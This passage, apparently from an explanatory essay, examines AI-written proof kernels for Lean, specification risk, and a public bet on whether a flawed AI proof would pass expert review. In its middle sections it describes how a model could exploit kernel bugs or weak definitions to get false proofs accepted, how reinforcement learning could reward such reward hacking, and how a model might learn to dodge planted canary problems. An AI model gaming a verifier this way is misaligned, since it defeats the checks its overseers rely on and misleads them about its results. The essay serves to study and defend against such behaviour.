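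A replacement kernel has no older kernel to make that comparison. If the system has distorted the definition of a valid proof or of a model, the error affects everything the new kernel accepts. A person therefore has to read every definition that a kernel's correctness theorem depends on, but can ignore the definitions inside a tactic.

### How people handled con-leche

Con-leche is the closest existing case to an AI system extending its own verifier, since Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof that it is consistent. The aim of the theorem came from Breitner, and the interpretation in set theory came from Carneiro.

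De Moura does not say who wrote the formal statement of this aim in Lean, or which parts of the work people read line by line. Breitner's "heavy supervision" could mean checking every definition or mostly steering the work. Anyone who relies on con-leche should want to know that someone other than Claude has read the definition of a model.

The official kernel could not do this for them, because it checked only that the proof establishes the theorem as written.

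A successful proof can be good evidence that the definitions are right, as Xena argues for the classification of finite simple groups. But a proof of a soundness theorem can succeed because the definitions are too weak, since a weaker definition of a model makes it easier to prove that every accepted environment has one. A proof of con-leche's theorem is therefore little evidence that its definitions are strong enough.

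Lean's developers also kept control over whether to switch kernels. They added con-leche alongside the other kernels instead of replacing the official one. De Moura asks users to write to the Lean FRO if the kernels disagree about a proof. This is slower than switching automatically, as Milawa does, but if con-leche's specification had a mistake, users would still have kernels that do not depend on that specification.

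### When the author can find kernel bugs

People who verify software usually assume that the author's mistakes are independent of the checker's. CompCert's developers had no reason to look for flaws in Coq. An AI system might be able to find such flaws. Claude did in Stérin's experiment, and OpenAI's model did in Lean's kernel, though both had been asked to.

This weakens the argument that con-leche could accept a false theorem only if three separate errors coincided. An author who knows of a bug in the old kernel can write faulty code and a faulty correctness proof that exploits the bug. Whether con-leche could accept a false theorem then depends on whether the old kernel has a bug that the author can find.

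A faulty kernel would also do more damage than an ordinary false theorem, because once people had adopted it, it could go on accepting false proofs even after somebody repaired the old kernel. People should therefore keep the full correctness proof of every extension and recheck it whenever they fix a soundness bug. They should recheck it with several kernels of different design, and not rely on the newest kernel to check its own successor.

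Training can make such exploits more likely. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Lean is attractive for this because a program can grade each proof without human help. But if the kernel has a bug, a false proof that exploits it earns the same reward as a real one. The exploit may even be more useful to the model than a real technique from number theory, which helps with only some problems about numbers, because a proof of False can be used to prove every statement in the training set. A model that found such a proof by chance could earn full reward on every problem, and training would quickly reinforce its use.

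That mechanism is inferred from how reinforcement learning works, but people who build proof assistants have the same worry. De Moura calls the soundness of the kernel essential for AI safety and warns that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." Human users think of shortcuts quickly too. In the forum discussion that Nowak started, Violeta Hernández recalled that when a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs was proposed, Lean users immediately thought of many ways to cheat it. She trusted Mathlib because people had scrutinised it, but regretted that Lean could not give the same assurance against someone who wanted to cheat.

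A developer could reduce the risk by rewarding a proof only when several kernels accept it. The developer could also include statements already known to be false among the training problems. If the checker accepted a proof of one, the developer would know that something was wrong. However, a model might learn to recognise these statements and not try to prove them, so the absence of such proofs would be only weak evidence that the checker is sound.

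So far there is no public sign that AI systems do this by themselves. As of 3 December 2026, Breitner had seen no agent try it unasked, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. He runs the Lean Kernel Arena and follows these bugs closely, so he would probably have heard of a public case. But such behaviour is most likely to occur in a company's own training runs, which outsiders rarely see.

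### A bet on a flawed proof

In September 2026, two people who work with formal methods made a public bet about whether a flawed AI proof would get past the experts. Max has about eight years' experience of using and researching formal methods, and also works in cybersecurity. Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. Max wins if all of the following happens within a year:

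- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it on Lean's forum, for example because it claims an important result.
- It takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a subtle weakness in Lean.

The stake is $256, which the loser will pay to a charity of the winner's choice.

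Both expect that people will find more soundness bugs and that some AI system will cheat, but they disagree about how long the cheating could escape notice.

Max points to the heavy spending on training models on tasks that a program can grade, and he thinks reinforcement learning has consistently produced models that cheat. He suspects that a model may already have cheated in Lean, because he can't tell whether OpenAI's researchers went looking for all the kernel bugs they reported or came across some when a model cheated. His work in security has taught him that no system is certain to be safe. One known attack changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, and he can imagine an innocent-looking tactic with a similar physical side effect.

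Thomas thinks that exploits are fragile and that Lean offers many ways to expose them. Investigators could automatically write out every declaration in a project as ordinary source code, which exposes the false Collatz disproof. Code that interferes with Lean's normal operation has to call certain distinctive functions, which are often easy to find with a text search. Investigators can also load the exported proof safely into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it however they like. He worries most about a small exploit hidden in a huge project, since AI models can produce 100 million lines of Lean. He admits that he paid little attention to errors in the trusted statement.

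Lean has since gained two verified kernels, which improves Thomas's chances. If a proof exploited a bug in the official kernel, con-leche would probably reject it, and the experts would know where to look. But con-leche cannot detect a wrong statement, so Max's best chance is probably a theorem whose definitions are too long for anyone to read carefully in two days.

The two of them agreed that a win for Max would be a sign of serious misalignment, meaning that the model was pursuing something other than what people wanted. But under the terms, Max could also win because of an honest mistake, since AI translators often change the meaning of a statement by accident. To learn whether the model had cheated, people would have to look at how it came to write the proof.

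### Programs that change how they run

Researchers have long been interested in programs that can alter themselves. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that proofs could now make such programs manageable. (She uses "computational reflection" in a broader sense, for any system that can inspect and modify itself.)

In a series of experimental Lisp languages that began with 3-LISP in the 1980s, a program could change the interpreter running it. This was elegant but made programs very hard to reason about. In 1998, Mitchell Wand showed why for one such setting. If a program can inspect the source code of any expression, then two expressions are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables. Even 1 + 1 and 2 are not interchangeable, because a program can inspect them and return different results. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which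 used rules of thumb to produce new ones, had a similar problem, since nothing guaranteed that the new rules were sound. Language designers mostly retreated to more limited features, such as macros.

According to Amin, self-modification became unmanageable because people had no practical way to check each change. Now proof checkers work at scale, and language models can propose changes together with proofs. Her design has three parts: the system that will change, a proposer, and a gate that admits a change only if it comes with the required evidence. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it.

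Her main example is a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the level below. The rule for applying a function is ordinary data on level 1, so a program on level 0 can request a replacement. The proposer must supply a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, which here means that any program that already gave a result still gives the same one. One proposed change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The gate admits this change, under which `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numeric result. `(+ 1 2)` would then give 6, so no such proof exists, and the gate refuses the change before it can take effect.

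A program can change the policy that a gate applies. That policy belongs to the level above, so any change to it has to pass the gate one level further up. But the evidence at each gate is a proof that Lean's kernel has checked, and the kernel is outside the tower. Like the table, this example supports the conclusion that a system can safely change much about itself as long as something it cannot change checks each step.

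I would be a mistake to read more than that into so small an example.

Amin lists open questions, including which laws about programs survive such changes and which systems and gates can never work together. The policy also permits some changes that people might regret. In most versions of Lisp, using a number as a function causes an error. If a change removed this error, a program that relied on it to stop would instead continue with a number. The gate would allow the change because the program originally had no result to preserve.

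### What the theorem leaves out

Whether the missing error matters depends on what people wanted from the program, which the policy does not describe. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the danger of such a gap between a formal statement and what its author meant.

In mathematics, people can usually reduce this risk by reading the definitions, though it may take a lot of work. According to Xena, the file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines of Lean, and a reader first has to find the few thousand that contain the relevant definitions. Max and Thomas disagree about the bet, but both want people to treat new definitions with the same suspicion as new axioms.

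There is often no agreed statement of what to prove about an AI system's behaviour. This goes beyond what the work on proof assistants shows, but it follows from a proof's need for a precise statement. Engineers can state precisely that a program never writes outside a certain folder, or that a kernel never accepts a proof of False. It is much harder to state precisely that an AI system is honest or does what its users intend, because such properties depend on what people believe and want.

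A formal definition can fail to capture the informal property it stands for. Suppose someone defines an honest system as one that never outputs a sentence it has marked as false. A system that never marks anything as false meets this definition. A verified kernel would correctly accept a proof that the system is honest in this sense, but the proof would not protect users from being misled.

Even a perfect verifier checks only the theorems that an AI system submits to it. If the system extends its verifier and proves every extension sound, people can rely on the theorems the verifier accepts. They still need other evidence about how the system will use those theorems and about everything it does without a proof.
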